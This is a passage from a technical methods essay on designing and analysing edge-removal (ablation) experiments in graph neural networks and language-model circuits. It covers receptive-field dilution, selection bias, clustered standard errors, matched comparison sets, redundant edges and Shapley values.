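Random edges appear to matter a good deal if we look only at the gap, but hardly at all if we look only at the correlation. By contrast, zeroing the 250 edges most strongly associated with high AUM removed 99.98% of the gap and left a correlation of about zero.

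The correlations are weaker evidence of a preserved ranking than they look. They are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the two sets of scores fit a straight line, not whether the questions kept their order. Using only the two extreme groups also tends to raise the correlation. For AUM and EL2N, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model again with the edges zeroed, so those results don't measure how much a frozen model relies on the edges.

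Their third score, which compares gradients, shows how a percentage can make a small change look large. For this score, they replaced activations with their means instead of zeros. With random edges, the gap grew by 61.92%, but the original gap was only 0.00485, and the average score moved by just 0.003. A percentage rise in loss can mislead in the same way when the intact model's loss is close to zero, so a report should give the absolute change too.

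### Dilution

Removing an edge from a GNN's input graph changes the output only at nodes within range of that edge. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) defines a node's receptive field in a K-layer model as all nodes at most K edges away.

The effect of a removal spreads one step per layer, as *RIPPLE++* (2026) describes for graphs that change over time. If the experimenter removes the arc from u to v, only v loses a message in layer 1, the one from u. In layer 2, v sends altered messages to its neighbours. After K layers, the change has reached nodes up to K − 1 steps from v.

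In a GCN, structural deletion affects nodes one step further away because the degree of v affects the coefficients on the messages it sends, so its neighbours' representations already change in layer 1. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Unlearning*, found that earlier work had often used the same range for every architecture. The correct range is K steps for GCN and K − 1 for GIN, GraphSAGE and the attention network GAT. Message suppression keeps the coefficients fixed, so it also reduces the range in a GCN to K − 1.

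Most of the test nodes may lie outside this range. If a removal raises the loss by 0.5 on each of 10 nodes out of 10,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rise is only 0.0005. A reader could easily mistake this for no effect, although the predictions at those 10 nodes are much worse.

The experimenter should report the average ΔL over the affected nodes and over all test nodes, along with the number of nodes in each group. The average over the affected nodes indicates how strongly their predictions depend on the removed edges, and the average over all test nodes indicates how much the removal harms the model's overall performance.

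Ding and colleagues find the affected nodes without working out the range by hand. They run a model with the same architecture but random parameters, with and without the edges, and list the nodes whose outputs differ. Any randomness in message passing, such as dropout, must be off. Random parameters are useful because a trained model's output at a node might not depend on a message that the architecture allows it to use. Leaving out such nodes would make the average effect look larger than it is.

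An edge out of range of every test node has a ΔL of exactly zero, whatever the model has learned. For example, a two-layer GNN can't use an edge five steps away. This zero comes from the number of layers, so it is not evidence that the edge is unimportant to the task. Such edges should not count as failed tests or fill up the comparison set, where they would make the target edges look unusually important.

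### Floors, ceilings and misplaced hooks

Accuracy is especially uninformative when the intact model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Huang (2026) demonstrated this in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* by removing the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small one at a time. Removing a head cuts all its outgoing edges at once.

The model had two tasks. In the copying task, the input was four words followed by the first three again, and the model had to supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones.

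Arithmetic accuracy was already at its lowest possible value, so no removal could reduce it further (a floor effect). When accuracy is near 100%, a large enough loss of confidence would cause mistakes, but a smaller one might not change any answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which falls by the same amount as cross-entropy rises. It averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, so it could fall further on both.

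The study also found a mistake in some existing code. An attention block computes an output for each head, places these outputs side by side, and mixes them in a final projection. The code used a hook, a function that intercepts a model's activations as it runs, to set one head's slice to zero. But it did this after the projection, when every slice already contained contributions from all the heads.

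Huang moved the hook to the point before the projection. The effects measured by the two versions correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The wrong version ran without an error and produced a plausible ranking, so the mistake was easy to miss.

Huang's code includes tests that would have caught the error. They check that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's slice and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. An experimenter working with a graph can likewise check that only the target entries change and that ΔL returns to zero once they are restored.

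### Choosing edges and testing them on the same examples

Many experiments first measure the effect of every edge and then report the largest effects. If both steps use the same examples, the chosen edges look more important than they are. Suppose none of 100 edges matters, but each measured ΔL contains independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of the 100 values will be about 0.025 on average. If the same edge is measured again on new examples, its ΔL will be zero on average.

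Huang avoided this by splitting the 200 copying examples in half, selecting the five heads with the largest effects on the first half (the discovery set) and testing them on the second. On the held-out half, removing a selected head lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). Huang compared this with 1,000 draws of five random heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 draws of other heads from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. None of these draws had as large an average effect as the selected heads.

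The selected heads therefore matter for copying, but they might matter just as much for other tasks. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for the average random draw, but about 8% of the random draws had a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads. In a planned rerun with 500 examples per task, the selected heads' difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of the random draws matched or exceeded it. The evidence for heads specific to copying is therefore weak in GPT-2 small. It is stronger in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the difference was 0.492.

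Choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, by its validation loss can create a similar bias. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is usually a good one, but its loss is also partly low by chance on those particular examples. Removing edges changes the model's predictions and removes some of this chance advantage, so ΔL measured on the same validation set tends to be too high. A careful design uses the validation set to choose the checkpoint, a discovery set to choose the edges, and a third set to measure ΔL.

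#### Hindsight bias

Selection can also make important edges look unimportant. Some methods search, one example at a time, for the smallest set of edges that preserves the model's prediction. Because the search is given the prediction, it can discard edges that the model used and keep a few that happen to give the same answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues named this problem "hindsight bias" in 2020.

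One experiment used a model that decides whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another. The model has to count every edge of both colours, but if the answer is "more black than blue", a single black edge is enough to reproduce it. Searching each example separately recovered only 16.7% of the edges that mattered, and GNNExplainer recovered 16.8%.

GraphMask, which replaces messages with a learned constant, avoids this problem. Its classifier learns from many examples and has no access to the final prediction on new ones. GraphMask recovered 100% of the relevant edges, compared with 26.2% for a version that optimized each example separately.

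#### How stable is the choice?

Even with a proper split, a different sample of examples might have led to different edges. Huang's ranking was very stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the ranks of all 144 heads in the two halves. Edges in language models can be much less stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when they used a faster gradient-based approximation.

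They then repeated the search for important edges on 100 bootstrap samples (datasets drawn with replacement from the original examples). On average, two searches shared 56% of the edges that either had found. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a set of edges stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method called CEAP that makes the selected edges more stable without making them noticeably less faithful to the model, so better search methods can remove part of the instability.

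### Uncertainty across examples

A frozen model without random components gives the same output every time, so ΔL on a particular test set is an exact number. The uncertainty concerns how far it would apply to other examples. To estimate this, the experimenter computes the change in loss for each example i and takes the average:

d_i = loss_i(without U) − loss_i(intact)

ΔL = average of d_i, with standard error s/√n

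Here, s is the standard deviation of the n differences. The 95% confidence interval is roughly ΔL ± 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. Pairing helps even more in edge removal, because most examples have nearly the same loss in both runs.

In the earlier example, the loss rose by 0.5 at ten of the 10,000 nodes, an average rise of 0.0005. If the loss varies between nodes with a standard deviation of 1, treating the two runs as separate samples gives a standard error of 0.014, far larger than the average rise. Using paired differences gives a standard error of only 0.00016, because 9,990 of the differences are zero.

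However, this calculation treats the ten affected nodes as independent. If they all lie around one removed edge, their losses rise together for the same reason, and they are closer to one observation than to ten. Miller gives a formula for such clusters, which adds up the deviations within each cluster c before squaring:

standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (d_i − ΔL) )² )

Treating the ten nodes as one cluster raises the standard error to 0.0005, as large as ΔL. The removal made these ten predictions worse, but a single neighbourhood provides little evidence about others.

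Ignoring clusters can greatly understate the uncertainty. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Bootstrap samples should also draw whole clusters. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. In a graph experiment, a cluster might be all the test nodes in one molecule, or all those near the same target edge.

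### Uncertainty across training runs

Using more test examples makes ΔL more precise for one trained model, but doesn't show whether a model trained the same way from a different random seed would depend on the same edges. A claim about an architecture or a training method therefore needs several models trained from different seeds, with each seed counted as one replicate.

Di Mauro and colleagues followed this rule. They averaged results over the graphs tested on each model, then over the four depths for each seed. This left ten values for each dataset and architecture pair, one per seed, and they computed confidence intervals by resampling those ten. They did not count graphs, depths or removal fractions as extra replications.

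The number of seeds also limits what a test can detect. *GraphNetz* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) points out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common test for paired results, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.00195 with ten seeds, even if all ten agree in direction. With five seeds the minimum is 0.0625, so the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Results also vary with how the data are split into training and test sets. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) compares this variation with the variation between random seeds on five graph datasets. The standard deviation of scores was 0.25 to 0.50 percentage points between seeds on a fixed split, and 0.56 to 1.00 points between splits. It was larger between splits on every dataset. These figures describe ordinary performance rather than ΔL, which may vary less because the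 same split affects both runs, but they are still a reason to repeat the experiment on several splits.

### Removal curves and the smallest detectable effect

Testing only one removal fraction can give a misleading result. If the fraction is too small, the effect may be indistinguishable from noise. If it is too large, the model may fail whichever edges are removed, and the target edges will look no more important than any others. A removal curve avoids this by showing ΔL at several fractions. Each larger set of removed edges usually contains the smaller ones, so the points on the curve are not independent confirmations of an effect.

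Before running the experiment, the researcher should also work out the smallest effect it could reliably detect. An effect of about 2.8 standard errors has an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 970 independent questions. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many.

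The same calculation applies to seeds. If ΔL has a standard deviation of 0.01 across trained models, ten seeds give a standard error of 0.0032 and a smallest detectable effect of about 0.009. Adding test examples can't reduce the part of this variation that comes from real differences between the models.

A confidence interval for ΔL that includes zero does not show that the edges are unimportant, because it may also include large effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance. In an edge-removal experiment, the researcher would first decide how large a ΔL would matter in practice, and would call the effect negligible only if the whole confidence interval fell within that limit.

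## Choosing the edges to compare against

Suppose removing 50 edges raises a model's loss by 0.04. Those edges may be important, but removing any other 50 might have raised the loss as much. To find out, the experimenter removes other sets of 50 edges in the same way and measures how much the loss rises each time.

That damage can be large, as it was for the random cuts on the Roman-Empire benchmark described earlier. Target edges can also differ from most edges in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. For example, they may carry larger weights or lie closer to the nodes whose labels the model predicts. A good comparison set matches the target edges on these properties.

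### Drawing the sets and calculating a p-value

Before drawing any sets, the experimenter fixes the target set, the intervention, the loss and the held-out examples. The procedure is then:

1. List the pool of eligible edges, leaving out any that are too far from the test nodes to affect the loss.
2. Sort the pool into groups by the properties to be matched, such as edge type, and count the target edges in each group.
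3. Draw the same number of edges from each group, without replacement. If there is nothing to match except the number of edges, the whole pool is one group.
4. Remove the drawn edges from the frozen model's graph and compute ΔL.
5. Restore the edges and repeat steps 3 and 4, for example 999 times.

The empirical p-value is

p = (1 + number of draws at least as damaging as the target) / (1 + number of draws)

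Each 1 counts the target as one of the sets. If the target were a random draw from the pool, its ΔL would be equally likely to take any rank among all the values, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Without the 1s, a target that did more damage than every draw would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

The number of draws sets the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.01 for 99 draws and 0.001 for 999. An experimenter who tests 20 target sets and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20 needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which takes at least 399 draws. If each evaluation of the model takes a minute, 999 draws take almost 17 hours.

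A small p-value does not imply a large effect. If every comparison set raises the loss by 0.0001 to 0.0002 and the target raises it by 0.0003, p is 0.001, but the target hardly matters. Researchers should therefore report the target's ΔL minus the average ΔL of the comparison sets, and compute this difference for each training seed.

### The same number of edges

The simplest comparison set has as many edges as the target set, drawn at random from the whole pool. Removing it tests whether the number of edges removed is enough to explain the damage. If removing the target edges does more damage, the cause may still be their heavier weights, the unusual degrees of the nodes they connect, or their position in the graph.

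In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used this comparison on the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They trained the model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. When they altered the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text, the model usually applied the next move to the altered state.

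They then looked for the attention edges that carry the altered bit to the next prediction. Their score is the share of predictions that follow the altered state minus the share that follow the original one, so a fall in the score corresponds to a positive ΔL. In one version of the task, they chose a route of four edges. Removing it lowered the score, which started at about 0.78, by an average of 0.532 over eight held-out data splits.

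Removing four random edges lowered the score by a median of only 0.055 across 1,000 random sets. About four of those sets did at least as much damage as the route, which puts the route at the 99.6th percentile and gives a p-value of about 0.005. Removing the most damaging random set lowered the score by 1.022, so the route is unusually damaging but not the most damaging set of its size.

Shih and colleagues drew the random sets from 32 attention edges that they had already listed as candidates for carrying the bit. Drawing from all the model's attention edges would have made the test easier to pass, because many of those edges probably have nothing to do with the task. But they had chosen the four edges using a scan of single removals and two other data splits. Edges chosen because removing them does damage should rank high against random sets, so the p-value mainly confirms that the choice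 held up on new data.

### The same total weight or message size

Many models give each edge a weight, and removing the target edges may do more damage just because their weights are larger. To test this, the experimenter sorts the pool into narrow ranges of weight and draws as many edges from each range as there are target edges in it.

Suppose a model of road traffic has 10,000 edges, and the experimenter suspects that it depends on its hubs. The target is 50 edges attached to hubs, and removing them raises the loss by 0.040. The weights of these edges add up to 30, compared with about 10 for a typical random set of 50.

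| Comparison sets (invented data) | Median ΔL | Draws with ΔL of at least 0.040 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of edges | 0.012 | 4 of 999 | 0.005 |
| Same number and total weight | 0.033 | 180 of 999 | 0.181 |

In the count-matched comparison, removing the 50 hub edges hurts the model more than removing 50 typical edges. In the weight-matched comparison, removing other heavy edges often does as much damage. The experimenter therefore has no good evidence that being attached to a hub matters beyond the edge's weight.

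An edge with a large weight c_uv can still carry a small message, because the message from u to v in a GNN layer is c_uv · ψ(h_u, h_v), and ψ(h_u, h_v) may be small. For example, language models often give much of their attention to the first token, called an attention sink, although the vector it sends tends to be small. Suppressing an edge from an attention sink may therefore do less damage than suppressing a random edge with a lower weight. Structural deletion has a different effect, because the softmax then redistributes the sink's large share of attention among the other tokens.

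It is often better to match the comparison edges to the target edges by message size, which is the length of the vector c_uv · ψ(h_u, h_v), averaged over the held-out examples and summed over the layers. This rules out the explanation that removing the target edges has a different effect only because they carry larger messages. The difference could still come from where the messages go, since two messages of the same size can have very different effects on the output.

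### The same degrees at both ends

Removing one edge from a node with two neighbours takes away half of its incoming messages, while removing one from a node with 200 neighbours takes away 0.5%. But any change at the node with 200 neighbours can reach 200 others in the next layer. A node's degree can therefore raise or lower the damage from removing one of its edges, regardless of the information that edge carries.

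A degree-matched set contains, for each target edge, another edge whose endpoints have similar degrees. High-degree nodes rarely have exact matches, so the experimenter can group degrees into ranges that double in width, such as 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15, and choose edges whose endpoints fall in the same pair of ranges as the target's. If removing the matched set does less damage than removing the target edges, degree alone can't explain the difference, but edge type, position and message size still might.

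A random sample of edges tends to include more edges from high-degree nodes. If a hub has 500 of a graph's 10,000 edges, a random set of 50 contains 2.5 of them on average. A count-matched random set used to test a hypothesis about hubs therefore already includes some hub edges.

Cutting the same share of every neighbourhood also controls for the receiving node's degree. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* used this control to test whether its model had learned which neighbours to ignore. Edges that every attention head ignored led to nodes with an average degree of 5.6 to 5.7, compared with 4.2 for the edges the model kept, so removing random edges from the whole graph would have been a poor comparison.

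| Neighbours used by the trained model | Accuracy on Roman-Empire | Accuracy on Amazon-Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Those it learned to keep | 72.4% | 42.5% |
| All of them | 65.4% | 41.8% |
| A random selection, with the same share cut | 59.4% | 42.5% |

On Roman-Empire, the learned cuts did far less damage than random ones. To calculate a p-value in this direction, one would count the random draws that did *no more* damage than the learned cuts. The tie on Amazon-Ratings is weak evidence because the model ignored only about 1% of neighbours there, so a random cut of that size removed very few edges.

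The model ignores the neighbours with the lowest attention scores, while the control, a random cut, also removes some with high scores. The 13-point gap therefore shows that the scores distinguish more useful neighbours from less useful ones, but not that the ignored neighbours are harmful.

The row with all neighbours is better evidence of harm, but to restore the ignored neighbours, the researchers switched the model to an ordinary softmax, which also changed the weights of the neighbours the model had kept. On Amazon-Ratings, this switch lowered the score by 0.7 points although it restored only about 1% of neighbours. Some of the 7-point fall on Roman-Empire may likewise come from the changed weights.

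Controlling for degree can overturn a conclusion. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts how changing one gene's activity affects the others. They used simulated data, so they knew which of the 128 genes directly regulate which. For each altered gene, they took the six genes whose activity changed most and checked whether the model's attribution scores could pick out the ones that the altered gene regulates directly.

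The scores clearly beat two controls, one that chose target genes at random and one that shuffled the altered genes. But they did not do significantly better on the true network than on randomly rewired networks that kept each gene's numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues concluded that the scores were higher for genes with large changes in activity, whether or not those genes were direct targets.

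### The same type, layer and position

Removing edges of different types can have very different effects on a model. If most of a graph's edges are of one type that the model hardly depends on, a random comparison set will consist mostly of those edges, and almost any target set of another type might look important. Drawing a comparison set with the same number of edges of each type as the target set removes this problem.

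The experimenter should also match edges on their distance to the nodes whose predictions count towards the loss. In a two-layer GNN, an edge into a test node can affect that node's prediction in both layers, while an edge into one of its neighbours can affect the prediction only through its message in the first layer.

In a language model, the experimenter can match on layer, as Huang did for attention heads in GPT-2 small. Layer explained only a small part of the selected heads' effect in that experiment.

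Shih and colleagues made their comparison stricter by matching the types of edges in the route. Three of the route's four edges start at the token for the order-dependent bit, and one starts at the token for the next move. The researchers called this pattern the route's signature and drew random four-edge sets with the same signature.

| Random four-edge sets | Median fall in score | 95th percentile | Rank of the route (fall of 0.532) |
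|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 32 candidate edges | 0.055 | 0.254 | 99.6th percentile |
| Same signature | 0.093 | 0.336 | 99.0th percentile |

Random sets did more damage when they matched the signature, but only about one in 100 of these did as much damage as the route. The types of edges in the route therefore don't fully explain its effect.

The researchers also removed a control set of edges that started at the token for the other part of the state, which does not depend on the order of the moves. The score stayed close to its intact value, so the source of the information matters too. After they removed the route, the model still predicted the next bit correctly about 88% of the time on inputs without the altered bit. This check is useful alongside any comparison set, because removing edges can also lower a score by damaging the model in general.

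A match on type, layer and position still leaves differences in message size, unless the experimenter matches that as well.

### Matching several properties at once

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, shows how to control for two properties together. In the study, a language model ran an automated research loop to test 141 hypotheses about how models of gene activity represent genes. Many concerned whether the distances between these representations indicate which genes regulate each other.

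The main rival explanation was that genes active together have similar representations, whether or not one regulates the other. Kendiukhov therefore sorted gene pairs into five ranges by how strongly their activity correlates and five by graph degree, giving up to 25 groups. The control shuffled the labels "regulates" and "does not regulate" only within each group, so each group kept the same number of regulating pairs as in the real data.

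An edge-removal experiment can use the same method by shuffling the label "target" among edges in the same group. The groups shouldn't be too narrow. If the only group has six edges and five are targets, there are only six ways to choose the targets, so 999 draws will repeat the same six sets and the p-value can't fall much below one in six.

The study's strictest test required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every type of control. Of 111 hypotheses about particular kinds of structure, about 27 passed their main control, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest test. The rule guards against choosing whichever control gives the best result, but one badly chosen control can hide a real effect.

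### The next-ranked edges

Some targets come from a search that ranks every edge by its estimated importance. Random edges are then a weak comparison, because if the ranking is useful, removing the target should easily have a larger effect than removing random edges. Comparing the target with the edges ranked just below it is a harder test.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this for the 20 edges ranked most important for distinguishing living from non-living things. The researchers removed the edges ranked 21–40, then those ranked 41–60, and so on down to rank 200. They also removed 100 random sets of 20 edges from the same range of ranks. The table gives the remaining faithfulness, where 1 means the behaviour was intact.

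| Model | Top 20 removed | Most damaging block of 20 | Most damaging random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

In every model, removing the top 20 edges did much more damage than removing the next 20, so importance did not decline gradually down the ranking. The researchers chose the edges using 500 examples and measured the damage on at least 3,800 others, so the gap is unlikely to come from overfitting to those 500.

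Removing any of the random sets did less damage than removing the top 20, so the formula would give a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. But the search picked the top 20 for their predicted importance rather than drawing them at random from the pool, so the size of the difference in damage is more informative here than the p-value.

The comparison also does not show whether these edges are specific to living and non-living things. Each pair of prompts differed only in the verb, as in "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The edge from the input to the first MLP was among the highest ranked, and cutting it may disrupt any behaviour that depends on the verb. The researchers could test this by removing the same edges while the model performs another task that depends on the verb.

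### When matching goes wrong

#### Matching on the property under test

If the hypothesis is that a model depends on hubs, a degree-matched comparison set will consist of other edges attached to hubs. Removing either set should then do similar damage, even if the hypothesis is true. This mistake is called overmatching. It also happens if an experimenter tests the importance of bridges and matches edges on how well they connect separate communities.

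The matched property can be a consequence of the property under test, and this can be hard to recognize. In the invented traffic example, the model may have learned large weights for some edges because they are attached to hubs. If so, matching on weight removes part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure. The p-value of 0.005 comes from testing whether hub edges matter more than typical edges, and the p-value of 0.181 comes from testing whether they matter more than other edges of the same weight. A report should give both p-values and state which comparison each one is for.

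#### Hubs without a match

The largest hub in a graph may have 500 neighbours while the next largest has 60. In that case, no edge elsewhere is a good match for the hub's edges. Widening the range of degrees to include the smaller hub would provide edges to compare against, but they would still be a poor match.

One option is to compare the hub's edges with each other, for example by removing its edges to one class of node and, separately, an equal number of its other edges. This can show which of the hub's edges matter, but not whether the hub matters more than other nodes. Another option is to test only the target edges that have matches. If 30 of 50 have matches, the experimenter has to recompute the target's ΔL for those 30 and limit the conclusion to them.

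#### Overlap with the target

A comparison set that contains some of the target edges tends to do similar damage, which can make the target look less special. This hardly matters in a pool of 10,000 edges, where a random set of 50 shares an average of only 0.25 edges with a target of 50, but it matters in a small pool. If an experimenter draws four edges at random from a pool of 32 that includes the four target edges, there is a 43% chance that the set shares at least one edge with the target.

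Excluding the target edges from the pool can create the opposite error. Suppose removing one of the 32 edges causes nearly all the damage. Four target edges chosen at random have a 12.5% chance of including it. When they do, no comparison set can match the target's damage, so p takes its smallest possible value and the random target looks highly significant.

The p-value formula therefore requires a pool that includes the target edges. Sets that exclude them, like those in the animacy study, can still show whether removing other edges can do as much damage.

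#### Sets that disconnect the graph

Removing random edges can cut a graph into pieces or leave nodes with no neighbours. In the four-node example, c–d is the only edge of node d, so removing it isolates d. Removing target edges inside a dense cluster may leave every node connected, while removing a random set of the same size isolates several. If the model handles isolated nodes badly, removing the random sets will do more damage for that reason alone, and an important target may look no more important than they do.

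The experimenter can detect this by counting the isolated nodes and separate pieces after each removal. If removing the target edges leaves the graph in one piece, the experimenter can compare against only those draws that do the same. But this rule excludes bridges, which are edges that form the only link between two parts of the graph, so it would be another case of overmatching in a test of whether the model depends on them.

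## Redundant and interacting edges

A small loss increase after removing an edge does not show that the model ignores that edge, because the same information may reach the prediction by another path. Suppose a node receives a message of 1 along each of two edges, a and b, and adds the messages. The correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. An "either-edge" model caps the sum at 1, so its output is still correct if one edge is removed. A "both-edges" model outputs the sum minus 1, with a minimum of 0, so its output is correct only when both edges are present.

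| Edges removed | Loss of the either-edge model | Loss of the both-edges model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

The either-edge model performs just as well after losing one edge but fails completely after losing both. An experimenter who tested only single edges would conclude that neither matters. In the both-edges model, the increases in loss from removing each edge separately add up to 2, but removing both together raises the loss by only 1.

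The interaction between two edges measures how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects:

I(a, b) = ΔL({a, b}) − ΔL({a}) − ΔL({b})

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the either-edge model and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the both-edges model. A positive interaction indicates redundancy, meaning that either edge can replace the other. A negative interaction indicates synergy, meaning that each edge is useful only alongside the other. If the interaction is zero, the effect of removing both edges equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

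Some papers use the opposite sign convention. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) measures how the model's output changes when parts of the graph are added, so its positive values indicate synergy.

The sign of the interaction can also depend on the performance measure. Suppose each of two edges adds 2 to the right answer's margin over the wrong one, whether or not the other edge is present. Their interaction is then zero on the margin, but it can be positive or negative on the error rate. If the margin with both edges present is 3, the answer stays right after one removal and becomes wrong after two, so the interaction is 1. If that margin is 1, a single removal already makes the answer wrong, so the interaction is −1. The interaction is therefore worth computing on the margin as well as on the loss.

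### Which edges to remove together

Several methods divide the loss among the edges of a target set. The table shows how much loss each method assigns to a and b in the toy models, and how many times the experimenter has to run the model on the held-out data.

| Method | Either-edge model | Both-edges model | Runs for n edges | Runs for 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one edge at a time | a 0, b 0 | a 1, b 1 | n + 1 | 21 |
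| Remove all but one edge | a 1, b 1 | a 0, b 0 | n + 1 | 21 |
| Remove a, then b as well | a 0, b 1 | a 1, b 0 | n + 1 | 21 |
| Average over all orders | a 0.5, b 0.5 | a 0.5, b 0.5 | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |

Removing all but one edge in the target set tests what that edge can do alone. The edge's score is the loss with the whole set removed minus the loss with only that edge kept. This test finds redundant edges that single removals miss, but it misses edges that work only together. Running it alongside single removals takes little compute and distinguishes the two toy models. Measuring the interaction of every pair takes 211 runs for 20 edges.

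Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the same contrast to sort the edges of GPT-2 small. One search starts from an intact run and corrupts edges, and the other starts from a corrupted run and restores them. Edges that matter only when corrupted form AND gates, edges that matter only when restored form OR gates, and edges that matter both ways form ADDER gates, whose effects add up. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges, or some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group.

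To check the sorting, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading into the same component, 30 times per component, and measured how much the output distribution changed. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR edges leading into a component almost always came from components with the same function, which suggests they back each other up. AND edges typically came from components with different functions.

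#### The order of removal

Cumulative removal takes out edges one at a time without restoring them, and assigns each edge the extra loss at its step. It assigns all of the extra loss to the last edge removed in the either-edge model, and to the first edge removed in the both-edges model. A removal curve therefore needs a stated order, such as heaviest edge first, and running the reverse order as well shows how much the order matters.

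Automated searches for important edges have the same problem. If a search discards each edge whose removal does little damage, it will discard whichever of two redundant edges it tests first and keep the other. Chen and colleagues found that circuits varied less between random seeds when the search used both corruption and restoration. Training can also select arbitrarily between redundant edges. Tai, Zhong and colleagues identify redundancy as the root cause of inconsistent explanations from models trained with different seeds (*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, 2025).

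#### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. For an edge e in a target set U of n edges, it is

φ(e) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ ΔL(S ∪ {e}) − ΔL(S) ]

S runs over every set of target edges that doesn't contain e, and |S| is its size. The first bracket is the share of all removal orders in which exactly the edges in S come before e. The second is the extra loss from removing e when the edges in S are already gone. The values of all the edges add up to ΔL(U), so the method counts all of the damage exactly once.

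However, a and b each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both toy models. Shapley values divide the damage fairly between the edges, but the interaction is still needed to tell whether the edges are redundant or synergistic.

Computing exact Shapley values takes too many model runs as the number of edges grows, so researchers usually estimate them from random samples. Removing 20 edges in 100 random orders takes 1,902 runs, because the first and last graphs are the same in every order and need only one run each. *Federated GNNs for EEG-Based Stroke Assessment* (2024) estimates a Shapley value for each connection in a brain network from random subsets of edges. *GNNShap* (2024) speeds up such estimates with better sampling, pruning and parallel computation.

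Muschalik and colleagues reduce the number of model runs without sampling. Nodes that don't all fall within one node's receptive field can't interact, so the method skips those combinations. For a molecule of 30 atoms, this cuts the number of runs from about a billion to 7,693. The method requires a linear readout, and its players are atoms rather than bonds. They mask the atoms' features instead of cutting the graph apart, because GNNs trained on whole molecules perform poorly on isolated fragments. Shapley values for edges have the same problem, since many of the runs use graphs with most of the target edges missing.

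None of these methods detects a backup outside the target set. If the target contains only edge a, and b is elsewhere in the graph, all four methods give edge a a loss of zero in the either-edge model. The experimenter can check for such a backup by removing likely substitutes, such as other edges from the same neighbourhood, and seeing whether the target's ΔL rises.

### Predicting redundancy from the graph

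Testing combinations of edges takes a lot of compute, so a score that predicts redundancy from the graph alone would be useful. *Lethe*, an October 2026 benchmark for methods that make a trained GNN forget chosen edges, proposes one called WalkCentrality, which is based on how a GCN spreads information.

Let Â be the adjacency matrix with self-loops added and each entry multiplied by its degree coefficient. If we ignore the learned weights and nonlinear steps, each GCN layer multiplies the node features X by Â, so k layers compute Âᵏ X. The entry of Âᵏ for nodes u and v is the sum of the weights of all k-step walks from u to v, including walks that revisit nodes. The weight of a walk is the product of the entries of Â along it.

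A walk that crosses the edge from i to j after t steps has three parts: t steps that end at i, the edge itself, and k − t − 1 steps that start at j. The total weight of all such walks, from any start to any end, is

(1ᵀ Âᵗ)_i · Â_ij · (Âᵏ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ 1)_j

where 1 is a column of ones. WalkCentrality leaves out the edge's own weight, Â_ij, and adds up the rest over every position the edge can have in the walk:

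WalkCentrality(i, j) = Σ_t (1ᵀ Âᵗ)_i · (Âᵏ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ 1)_j, for t from 0 to k − 1

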